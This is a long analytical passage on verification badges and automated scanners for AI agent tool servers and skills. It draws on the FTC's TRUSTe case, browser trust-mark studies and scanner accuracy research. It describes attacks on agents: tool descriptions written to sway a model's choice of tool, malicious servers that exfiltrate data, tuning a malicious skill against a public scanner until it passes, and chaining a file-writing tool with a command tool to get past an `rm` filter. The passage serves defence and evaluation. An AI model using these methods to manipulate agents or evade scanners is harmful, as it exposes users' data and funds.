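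TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status and who was in its programmes. The FTC (2015) made the order final in March 2015. PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports TRUSTe's defence that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved customers on multi-year contracts. The payment came to less than $200 per missed review, which may well have been cheaper than doing the reviews.

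The agency only had to allege that TRUSTe had promised a yearly check and hadn't done it. It didn't have to show that any certified site had mistreated its users. A certifier that sold monthly rescans of tool servers and skipped them would face the same kind of complaint.

It's less clear what would happen to an issuer whose badge is vague. The FTC tells businesses that seals are persuasive because consumers can't check the underlying claims themselves, and that whatever a seal conveys must be truthful. A plain "verified" tick might be deceptive if users thought the issuer had reviewed the server's security when it had checked only a name. But someone would have to show that users read the tick that way, and a clear explanation beside it would help the issuer. The case against TRUSTe was easier because TRUSTe had put the promise it broke in writing.

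The publisher and the certifier can both be at fault over the same badge. The US Federal Trade Commission said TRUSTe had given its members the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers by supplying wording that described TRUSTe as a non-profit, then recertifying sites that still used it after TRUSTe became a for-profit company. A certifier that knowingly let a publisher keep displaying an expired badge might face a similar charge.

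An unwanted side effect of this kind of enforcement is that an issuer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence in their most serious mistakes, so that they would have to take reasonable care whatever their terms said. That would probably improve reviews, but it would also raise prices and might drive small certifiers out of the market. European law already makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products, even when they are not at fault. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's insurance rule for assessors, there should at least be money to pay a claim if a court finds an assessor at fault.

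### Making it cheaper to say no

Certifiers could deal with much of this conflict of interest by changing how they work and who pays them. Accreditation would be a good start, because an accredited auditor has a supervisor that can revoke its right to certify, so it could lose more than one customer's fee by passing bad servers. This only works if the supervisor checks the auditor's work. TRUSTe missed reviews for about seven years before the Federal Trade Commission acted.

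Random re-testing would make it riskier for a publisher to behave well only during the review. If a certifier re-tested a random 5% of its servers each month, a server that had turned bad would have a 54% chance of going untested for a year (0.95^12). At 20% a month, the chance falls to 7%. The tester should use an ordinary customer's account, not a known reviewer's.

A public log of refusals and withdrawals would let outsiders see whether a certifier ever denies certification. The Act's reporting rule requires European assessors to report these decisions to their supervisor, but it doesn't require them to tell the public. TRUSTe published reports on complaints but didn't update the list from June 2004 until spring 2006, when a draft of Edelman's paper was circulating. The log could use the tamper-evident method that Sigstore uses for build records, so that a certifier couldn't delete entries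 unnoticed.

Changing who pays assessors would probably help the most. CraftedTrust's customers pay for the review whether or not they pass, which is better than paying only for a pass, but a publisher that fails still has little reason to come back. The companies that run assistants could instead pay fixed amounts into a common fund, which would choose an assessor for each server. The publisher would then have no fee to withhold and no choice of assessor. The fund would need rules to keep its largest contributors from steering assessors towards their own servers or away from a rival's.

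Careful review would still be slow with any of these changes. When Edelman studied BBBOnLine, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the programme to new applicants. An equally careful certifier might be able to review the few hundred tool servers that banks and hospitals use most, but it couldn't keep up with the thousands of new ones that appear each month.

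## The case against a single badge

A careful certifier can't keep up with thousands of new servers a month, so most servers will have a few partial checks at best. People who object to a single "verified" mark want each check reported separately to users and clients. They also want limits on what a server can do, so that a mistaken review does less harm.

### One tick, several claims

Suppose version 1.2.0 of a weather server has a verified name and a signed build. A scanner passed version 1.1.0 in July, and nobody has ever read the source. A directory could cite these three checks to justify a "verified" badge, but a user who sees the badge will probably assume the server is safe, which none of the checks established. A single badge is also hard to correct. If the scan turns out to be wrong, the issuer has to either withdraw the badge, even though the name and build are still fine, or leave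 it in place despite the faulty scan.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) argues for separate evidence using data on agent skills, not tool servers. The data cover 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June. Almost all of them (99.5%) had at least one automated review-status field, and 99.8% named an owner. But 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and 85% of the readable ones contained signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network. A skill's page could therefore look well documented even though no user had starred or commented on it.

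Xiong and Zhang conclude that registries shouldn't merge their checks into "a single authoritative badge", especially since the results from ClawHub's three scanners conflicted for more than a third of the skills they all covered. They would have registries show what kind of review took place, when, on which version and with what evidence. They also advise against building downloads or stars into a lasting score. In their data, the link between a skill's downloads and whether it stayed listed changed direction between March and June.

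For the weather server, a display along these lines might look like this, with Schipper's three grades of evidence in the last column:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the name? | The GitHub account `username`, on 3 August | Reported by the official registry |
| Where did the package come from? | Version 1.2.0, built from a named commit | Attested by a signed record |
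| Did a scan find anything? | Nothing found in version 1.1.0, on 10 July | Inferred from patterns |
| Has a person reviewed it? | Never examined | None |

A tick most easily hides the case in the last row. Xiong and Zhang treat a skill as unknown if its text is missing or unreadable, which applied to 851 skills, and they would put these in a separate queue instead of counting them as clean. Schipper, who runs a scanner, also has a label for the opposite case, where a server has a poor grade even though the scanner never read its source. His index contains 101 of these servers, and reading their source could only make their grades worse.

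Even a "nothing found" result needs an explanation of how thorough the search was. Schipper captured the tools of 33,222 servers, and his keyword-based detector raised no permission flag on 82% of them. He points out that this means only that the detector found no matching keywords.

### How people read security marks

The best evidence on how people read these badges comes from web browsers, whose makers tested two such marks and then withdrew both. The first was for companies with an extended validation (EV) certificate. A company had to prove its legal identity to get one, and the browser then showed its legal name beside the web address. This is close to publisher verification for a tool server.

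Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid the name from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of users, and most of the data came from two weeks in January 2019. If people relied on the name, its absence should have made them more cautious:

| On sites with an EV certificate | Name shown | Name hidden |
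|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page load | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page load | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Security details opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it may partly reflect accidental clicks on a large label. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a PayPal or HSBC login page. Some saw the wrong country beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group noticed something odd about the country, and the wrong country had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in.

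The field experiment took place on genuine sites, so it can't show whether a missing name would help someone who already had doubts about an address. Still, Chromium, the project behind Chrome, concluded from the results that the display didn't protect users as intended, and Chrome 77 moved the name into a panel that users had to open. Hofmann's *Intent to Ship* (2019) announced that Mozilla planned the same change for Firefox 70. The certificate industry objected. PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) argues that people need to know who is asking for their passwords and card numbers. They do need to know, but they don't seem to have used the display to find out.

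The padlock had nearly the opposite problem, because many people noticed it and read too much into it. It meant only that the connection to the site was secure. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States, showing each a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. At the end, all respondents were asked what the padlock meant and could choose several answers. Only 11% chose secure connection and nothing else, 59% chose it along with other assurances, and 30% didn't choose it. About half of all respondents thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

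The 11% figure comes from a strict test, since anyone who also ticked "the website is secure" counted as wrong. But misunderstanding the padlock seems to have made people more trusting. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that only 5% of adults in Britain understood the symbol.

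Google announced the padlock's removal in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023). According to 9to5Google, one reason was that nearly all phishing sites also had a secure connection, and therefore a padlock. A malicious tool server with a verified name would similarly have a badge.

Installing a tool server is a single deliberate choice, so people may look more carefully than they do when glancing at an address bar. I still expect many users to ignore a publisher's legal name and read a plain tick as a promise of safety.

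### How AI agents choose between tools

Often the model picks the tool, so it matters whether a model is swayed by claims of trustworthiness. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two tools that did exactly the same thing. They added a sentence to one tool's description and ran every test in both orders, because models tend to favour the first tool on the list. (A model could call both tools, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.)

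| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited vs original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited vs original |
|---|---|---|
| "Trusted by Google." | 59.3% vs 44.6% | 37.8% vs 37.8% |
| "Developed by Google." | 66.7% vs 46.5% | 37.4% vs 37.6% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% vs 18.6% | 47.7% vs 27.1% |

Assertive wording in a tool's description increased its use far more than any famous name did. When the description called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and told the model to use it at every opportunity, both models used it more than seven times as often as the original.

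Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, ran a similar test on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points. The phrase closest to a badge, "Vouched for by well-known software architects", added 24 points for mini and a statistically insignificant 7 for nano. No single kind of praise had a significant effect in a final test on new types of task, although that test could have missed modest effects. In earlier exploratory trials, no single kind changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's picks much.

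So a claim of trust sways some models but not others, and larger current models may behave differently. More worrying, the small models gave checkable facts no extra weight. Describing a weather tool as "world-class" helped it about as much as stating the resolution of its forecasts. Praise also made nano more likely to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a task exceeded one tool's numeric limit, such as a 300 MB file for a tool with a 5 MB maximum, nano chose that tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it.

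Wang recommends that registries show limits in fixed fields, keep sales text away from the model and vary the order of tools. When listings contained praise, replacing the prose with fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%. Somebody would still have to check that the fields were true, and Wang didn't test that step.

### A signed field and a typed sentence

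A developer can type "verified by Anthropic" into a description, but only the issuer can create a signed mark. The issuer signs a record that includes the file's fingerprint, so the client's check fails if a developer edits the record or attaches it to another file.

The model can't verify the mark by reading it, because a hostile developer can imitate any mark that the client pastes into the same text as the description. The client itself has to verify the mark and keep it somewhere the developer can't write.

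Even a genuine mark may not improve the model's judgement. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied only whether a statement came from a trusted source. Across 450 constructed tasks, this changed the agents' actions in at most 5.4% of cases. The agents noticed the source, but untrusted statements still influenced what they did.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested how agents respond to claims from other agents, using claims that were true in one version of a task and false in another. When the sender had both proof of identity and a grant of authority, Claude was 33 to 42 points more likely to take a protected action on a false claim. The increase for true claims was similar, so Claude became more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Proof of identity alone might have a smaller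 effect, since the test combined it with authority. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) likewise found that reliability labels only partly stopped agents from accepting wrong search results.

These results favour enforcing a rule in the client over giving the model a hint. A client that refuses unsigned servers doesn't depend on how the model interprets the word "verified".

### Servers from outside any catalogue

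Badges don't help if the server never passes through a place that issues or checks them. The fake helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster, which Apiiro reported on 26 November 2026, came directly from GitHub. In Apiiro's test, according to The Hacker News, the malware fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after the server started. One part of the malware replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of 23 built-in addresses, which had received about $49,900 by mid-November.

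The attackers made their repositories easy to find. One ranked first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried, and a bot made nearly all the commits, so the projects looked active. Apiiro counted 36 live repositories across the operation, and GitHub had removed 17 by the day of the report, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The lack of a badge wouldn't have worried anyone, since users don't expect one on a GitHub page.

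Agents can make the same mistake without a person searching. The security firm Island found more than 800 malicious repositories posing as skills or tool servers, which appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues. It warns that attackers can target agents that look for new tools themselves. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data. A badge could affect these choices only if the client looked up each server before installing it.

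### Limits in place of trust

A client or an employer can restrict servers without settling whether they are trustworthy. The main options are an approved list, narrow permissions, isolation and confirmation of risky actions. They work against different failures:

| Limit | Fake crypto servers | A mail server that secretly copies messages | An honest server with a security hole |
|---|---|---|---|
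| Approved list that the client enforces | Blocks them | Helps only if the approvers notice | Leaves fewer servers to fix |
| Narrow permissions on accounts | Little help, since the malware attacks the user's machine | Little help, since the server needs the mail | Reduces what an attacker can reach |
| Isolation in a container | Keeps them from the browser and clipboard | Little help | Can block access to internal systems |
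| Confirmation of each call | No help, since the malware starts first | Little help, since the user sees an ordinary email | Helps if the user notices an odd request |

An approved list is the only one of these that would have kept the fake crypto servers off the machine. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that companies could restrict agents to trusted vendors' tools, or require someone to certify a tool's labels before it is connected. Like a badge, such a list is a yes-or-no judgement, but the people who make it, unlike a public issuer, know what the company needs the server for and which data it will handle.

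Isolation helps most with local servers. A remote server doesn't run on the user's machine, so the useful limit is on what the client sends it. Neither limit does much to stop a server from misusing the access it needs for its job, so someone's judgement of the developer still matters.

Some researchers would base a skill's permissions directly on the evidence about it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes four fixed levels for agent skills: unverified, declared, tested and formal. Every skill starts as unverified, and a higher level gives it more freedom. The operator sets the level in advance, and the software never raises it during a session. The proposal avoids a sliding trust score because an agent might gain slightly more permission each time by arguing for it.

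*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a similar scheme for tools that web pages offer to an agent in the browser. A tool can run directly if its origin is verified and it behaves as declared. Tools that declare they will change their local environment get an extra check, and the system blocks tools with no valid origin or with observed violations. The origin check fails against an attacker who operates from the same web origin as the legitimate tools, because the attacker's tools also get valid credentials.

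### Most users need a default

One objection to replacing a single badge with separate evidence is that few people will read a table of evidence before adding a calendar server. The browser studies support this. Chrome users opened the security details on one page load in 400 when the company's name was displayed, and on about one in 5,000 when it wasn't. In the padlock survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues found that seeing more detail reassured people, though their comments suggested a poor understanding of certificates. Separate evidence could therefore reassure users without informing them. Even ThreatRoundup, writing about servers that no badge would have stopped, advises readers to use the vendor's own GitHub organisation or a registry with verified publishers.

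Supporters of separate evidence can accept this and let the client use the evidence to set a default. For example, if a server has a verified name and a signed build, the client could install it in a container and ask the user before granting it access to files. The client could refuse any server on a malware list. A bank could use the same records to set stricter rules. The user would see a simple decision, and anyone could look up the reasons.

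Accepting default rules concedes part of the case against a single badge, because whoever writes them decides which servers most people use. That would probably be the companies that run the assistants, so the worries about gatekeepers would return. But a rival client or an employer could apply different rules to the same published facts, which they couldn't do if the issuer published only a badge.

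Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings over reassuring marks. Browsers can warn about insecure connections because secure ones are now normal, but signed builds are still rare among tool servers. A client that warned about every unsigned server would interrupt almost every installation, and users would soon learn to click through the warnings. For now, warnings would make more sense for rarer and stronger signs of trouble, such as a malware report or an update that lacks the server's usual attestation.

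## How much automated scans detect

A client needs accurate records to set sensible defaults. For most servers, the only record about the code itself will be an automated scan. In 2026, several groups compared scanners with each other and with human judgement. They studied agent skills more closely than tool servers, so some of the best figures come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of skills.

### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

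ClawHub added outside scanning in February 2026, after the ClawHavoc campaign. It used VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many companies' antivirus engines. If VirusTotal had no record of a skill, ClawHub uploaded the package for analysis by a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. According to VirusTotal (2026), the model reads the whole skill, starting with its main instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and continuing to any scripts the instructions refer to. OpenClaw automatically approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. The maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a cleverly hidden instruction to the agent might still get through (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026).

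By the end of May, ClawHub had a longer process, which Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe. Three scanners examined each skill:

- *Static analysis* matches patterns in the text and code, such as a password written into a script or a command that deletes files.
- *VirusTotal* runs the files past about seventy antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of any web addresses.
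- *SkillSpector*, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to reason about the instructions. It might flag a skill that asks for much more access than its purpose requires.

ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then gave all three results to another language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills), along with the skill's origin and moderation history. The model issued the final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, and rated its confidence as high in 87% of cases.

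ClawScan doesn't run the skill, as ClawHub states on its results pages. It can flag an instruction to download a program, but it doesn't monitor what the program does.

The process has kept changing. By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed three parts: SkillSpector, the A.I.G scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawScan's own analysis. VirusTotal was no longer listed. Users now see a status, such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level based on how much power the skill has. A publishing skill might get Review and Medium because it can post from the user's account, even if it does exactly what its description says.

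A Pass means that the audit found "no visible issue above low risk". ClawHub hides low-confidence findings, so a skill with a Pass may have some that users never see. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub sensibly rejects any skill that contains them.

### Scanners that flag different skills

Two scanners can disagree even about a very simple attack. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote a test skill that claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints every environment variable on the machine, which often include passwords. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) shows that SkillSpector found a serious problem in the script and recommended caution, while Cisco's skill scanner found nothing and rated the skill safe. Cisco's scanner doesn't seem to have used its optional language model in this example.

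Koc and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement across 67,453 skills, nearly everything public on ClawHub on 31 May:

| | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| At least one of the three | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Most flagged skills (81.9%) had a flag from only one scanner. This is mostly because SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry, and it accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. But VirusTotal and static analysis, the two more selective scanners, hardly agreed either. They had 586 flagged skills in common, compared with about 343 if each had flagged skills independently at random.

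The pattern becomes clearer when the skills are grouped by ClawScan's final verdict:

| Verdict | Skills | SkillSpector flagged | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector accounts for most of the suspicious group and VirusTotal for most of the malicious group, probably because they look for different things. Antivirus engines detect harmful programs but don't check whether a skill needs the access it requests. SkillSpector does check this, but it may not scan the program bundled with the skill.

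Some skills are hard to reduce to one label. A skill called `granola` copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from their desktop app. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because it openly discloses what it does. A known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku televisions was rated suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram and didn't make this clear. ClawScan rated a browser skill malicious for promoting ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, although the person installing it might not object to that.

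Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need several scanners, each for its own kind of risk. That seems reasonable, but scanners that are often wrong would also have low overlap. The study can't show which explanation is better because it has no human judgements to compare with. ClawScan's model saw the scanners' results before giving its verdict, so VirusTotal's 72.8% isn't a detection rate. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They acknowledge that the verdicts aren't ground truth and suggest having people label the disputed cases.

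### What human reviewers found

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They started with skills that had results from a language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal. They kept only those whose current version exactly matched an archived copy from March, to ensure that the scanners and reviewers had seen the same files. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the remaining 276 skills.

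Two people with five and seven years' experience in software security reviewed a sample of 180. They worked separately at first, without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. They flagged 69 skills and left 111 unflagged. The researchers then weighted the sample to represent all 276:

| Scanner | Sensitivity (share of problem skills it flagged) | Specificity (share of sound skills it left alone) | Precision (share of its flags that were right) |
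|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |

Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers' judgements implied that 24.16% needed a flag.

The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for instance about privacy or money, so a flagged skill isn't necessarily malware. They didn't flag a skill merely for having sensitive powers. Judging VirusTotal by its low sensitivity is therefore partly unfair, because its antivirus engines weren't built to notice that a skill handles private data carelessly. The 24.16% is the share of skills with a clean scan result that an experienced reviewer would have wanted to ask about, not the share that would attack their users. A user is unlikely to guess from a clean result that a skill raises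 such concerns.

Running all three scanners caught only slightly more of the skills that needed a flag than the language model caught by itself. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed a flag and that about 37 of those weren't flagged by any scanner, so the three together caught about 65%. Treating any scanner's flag as a warning would also have lowered precision to about 57%. A registry that adds scanners should check how many new problems each one finds, since more flags don't necessarily mean better coverage.

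### What a clean result is worth

The precision figures look respectable because problems were so common in this pool, at about 39% of skills. They would be much lower in a registry where problems are rare. Suppose that 1 entry in 100 is bad and the registry uses the language-model scanner. For 10,000 entries, the results would be:

| | Bad | Sound | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 61 | 1,853 | 3.2% |
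| Clean | 39 | 8,047 | 0.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a clean entry:

P(bad | clean) = (0.3894 × 0.01) / (0.3894 × 0.01 + 0.8128 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0048

A clean result therefore lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.5%. That improvement is real, but probably much smaller than people expect from a green tick. A flag raises the risk to about 3%, so a registry that blocked every flagged entry would turn away about thirty honest publishers for each bad one.

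A clean result from either of the other two scanners would lower the risk less, to about 0.8% with static analysis and 0.9% with VirusTotal. Flags from static analysis would be right slightly more often, about 4.5% of the time, because it rarely flags a sound entry.

The reliability of a scan result depends heavily on the share of entries that are malicious. In its first audit of ClawHub, Koi found that about 12% of skills were malicious. At that rate, about 31% of the language-model scanner's flags would have been correct, and an entry with a clean result would still have had about a 6% chance of being malicious. Users can't tell from a badge how common malicious entries are in the registry.

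### Why these rates may not transfer

These calculations show how scan results work in general, but the exact percentages are not reliable estimates for tool servers. The 276 skills are less than 0.5% of those with results from all three scanners, and they had not changed for months. The sample was also small, so the language model's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%.

Malicious entries may be easier or harder to detect than the broader concerns the human reviewers flagged. A known password stealer is easy for an antivirus engine to detect, but an attacker who writes new code and hides its purpose may get past all three scanners. Xiong and Zhang say their rates are specific to ClawHub in the first half of 2026.

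Skills also differ from tool servers. A skill is mostly written instructions, which a language model can read in full. A local tool server is mostly code, and its behavior may depend on libraries the scanner never opens. For a remote server, the scanner usually has only the tool definitions and the responses to test calls.

### Pattern matching on tool servers

Kraishan tested a pattern-based scanner on tool servers by checking 294 of its findings by hand, 42 for each of seven types of weakness:

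| Finding | Correct, out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A library with no fixed version | 39 | 0.93 |
| The user's credential passed on to another service | 33 | 0.79 |
| A server open to the network without a login | 30 | 0.71 |
| Web addresses fetched without a check | 30 | 0.71 |
| Passwords or keys stored carelessly | 16 | 0.38 |
| Broader access than the server needs | 10 | 0.24 |
| User input that can run as a command | 7 | 0.17 |

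Overall, 56% of the findings were correct, but accuracy varied by type of problem. Patterns work well if the problem is visible in one place, such as a settings file that doesn't specify an exact version of a library. For command injection, the last type in the table, the scanner would have to follow a value through the program to find out whether an attacker controls it and whether other code makes it safe first. The raw results overstated command injection by a factor of about six.

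Kraishan recommends letting the precise checks block a release automatically, and analyzing suspected command injections in more detail before a person sees them. A badge could use the same distinction, because a scanner can usually support the claim that all libraries have fixed versions, but not the claim that there is no command injection.

The test of what the scanner missed was weaker. Kraishan found real problems in 2 of 120 files (1.7%) that the scanner had passed. But the repositories averaged 19 files each, so a low rate per file could still leave many servers with an undetected problem. Kraishan also did all the labelling alone. Doubtful cases counted as false alarms, so the true precision may be a little higher.

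### When nearly every server gets a warning

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, examined scanners on a much larger scale by building MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different tool servers. Many public repositories don't run as published, so the researchers used AI agents to install the code, find what was missing and repair the setup until the server answered real requests. More than 37,000 of the servers can now be tested while running.

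Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also inconsistent with each other.

A server with five alerts still has a problem if only two are correct, so a majority of false alerts doesn't mean that most flagged servers were sound. But a warning that appears on 97% of servers barely helps a user choose between them. A directory that gave badges only to servers without alerts would reject nearly all of them, including many whose alerts were all false.

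The share of servers that get a warning depends at least as much on the scanner as on the servers. Kraishan's scanner, run on a different but overlapping kind of server population, flagged only 15% of servers. If a company advertises that its scanner finds problems in most servers on the market, buyers should therefore ask how many of those findings anyone has confirmed.

In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini examined 19,000 open-source tool servers and flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second Gemini agent removed the obviously invented ones and kept just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438, or 19%. The Gemini agents agreed with each other far more often than the Claude agent agreed with them, so using the same model to check its own findings may be less useful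 than it seems.

### Tests with known attacks

Alerts on public servers show how many of a scanner's alarms are false, but measuring how many attacks it misses requires servers already known to be hostile. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 120 such servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and tried two open-source scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught four servers, all with hostile text in their tool descriptions. Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) also performed poorly.

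That test is now mainly of historical interest, since scanners have had more than a year of development. It also weighted every kind of attack equally, although mcp-scan was built to find only some of them. But it showed early on that a scanner that focuses on descriptions can miss most of what a hostile server might do.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (September 2026) reports a test of Cisco's mcp-scanner on 1,907 sessions in which an agent used a tool server. The scanner checked the server's list of tools before the agent started. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of the harmless sessions, so a flag did not help identify tampered servers. The paper explains that the scanner missed hostile instructions in unfamiliar wording and couldn't detect changes to the server's program that left the list of tools unchanged.

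The researchers were promoting their own detectors. They also ran Cisco's scanner offline with its bundled pattern rules, and it might detect more with other settings. But no scanner can detect a change in the program by reading the tool list.

### The November 2026 comparison

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of detectors for tool servers. The researchers ran five detectors on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. They counted a report as confirmed only if the predicted effect, such as a new file or a running program, occurred.

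| Detector | Method | Confirmed, out of all reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | Language model plus program analysis | 124 of 150 | 83% |
| Language model alone | Reads the whole repository | 64 of 126 | 51% |
| A.I.G | Language model, from Tencent | 70 of 191 | 37% |
| Semgrep | Fixed code patterns | 27 of 141 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner | Compares code with descriptions, from Cisco | 0 of 2 | 0% |

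SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own system, first finds the code behind each tool and removes everything the tool doesn't use. A language model then proposes ways untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, and ordinary software rejects proposals that don't fit the structure of the code. Without the first step, precision fell to 21%, so much of the improvement came from giving the model the right code.

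The other detectors failed in different ways. A.I.G treated ordinary error messages as leaks of private information. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that an attacker could not reach. Cisco's scanner had a different task, checking whether each tool's behavior matched its description, so its zero result provides little evidence of how well it performs that task.

SCAN-MCP also looks for dangerous combinations of tools, which the other products didn't report. For example, a server might have one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks any containing `rm`, the command for deleting files. An attacker can use the first tool to save a script containing `rm`, then use the second to run it. Neither tool looks dangerous alone, and no code connects them, because the model or the user decides which tools to call and in what order. The researchers confirmed 19 such combinations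 in nine of the 100 servers.

SCAN-MCP missed real flaws in exchange for its high precision. A.I.G found 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP didn't report. Together the two systems found 148, so SCAN-MCP caught at most 71% of the existing flaws. Turning off SCAN-MCP's filters uncovered 44 more real flaws but raised the number of reports from 150 to 519. A badge issuer has to make the same choice between missing flaws and spending people's time on false alarms.

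The comparison also covers only one of the dangers a badge might address. Zha and colleagues assume that the server's developer is honest and that the attacker is someone else who can send it requests. The 83% precision for security holes therefore does not show how well SCAN-MCP would detect a server like `postmark-mcp`, whose developer was the attacker. Copying each email to an outside address may look like an ordinary feature of a mail server.

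Even at this precision, checking the results takes a lot of work. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports for 10,121 servers. If the rate from the sample holds, about 4,700 of them are false alarms, and somebody has to set up and test each server to find out which.

### Publishers can run the scanner first

OpenClaw lets anyone download ClawScan and run it with settings that match ClawHub's. Researchers can use it to reproduce results and suggest improvements, and honest developers can use it to fix problems before they publish. An attacker can also test a malicious skill against it, change the skill until it passes, and then upload it.

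If half of the bad publishers did this successfully, the scanner's sensitivity would fall from 61% to about 31%, and the chance that an entry with a clean result is bad would rise from 0.5% to almost 0.9%. If all of them did, that chance would be 1.2%, which is higher than the 1% average because the scanner would still wrongly flag almost a fifth of the sound entries and so remove them from the clean group. Honest publishers could also run the scanner and remove the cause of some false flags, but this would at best lower the figure towards 1%.

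The effect resembles the adverse selection behind TRUSTe's seals. It also means that a scanner's sensitivity may fall below the measured rate once its mark becomes valuable, because researchers usually test on entries whose publishers had little reason to prepare for it.

Keeping the scanner secret would help only somewhat, because ClawHub displays its results and an attacker could upload variations from a disposable account to see which ones pass. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from measuring the scanner's errors. It might be better to publish the main scanner and keep a few additional checks private. The registry could also look for accounts that upload many slight variations of a rejected entry, and scan old entries again when it adds a new check.

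Language models make the attacker's test a little less reliable. Zha and colleagues note that a hosted model may not give exactly the same answer twice, so a skill that passes the attacker's test could still fail the registry's scan. But an attacker can run the test several times and keep the version that passes most easily.

### Where scans work well

Scans are good at detecting malware that has already been identified. An antivirus engine can check every file in a registry quickly, and once one copy of a password stealer is known, the registry can find the others without anyone reading them. This is especially useful against mass uploads like those in ClawHavoc. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious. That figure is somewhat circular, but a human team probably couldn't have searched 67,453 skills for the same files.

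Automated scans are also reliable for checking simple facts about a server's code. Kraishan's check for libraries without fixed versions was right in 39 of 42 cases. Without a fixed version, a server can pick up a bad release of somebody else's library. This is a weakness rather than an attack, and the developer can usually correct it in a minute. A registry could reasonably refuse an entry for this reason and tell the developer which line to change.

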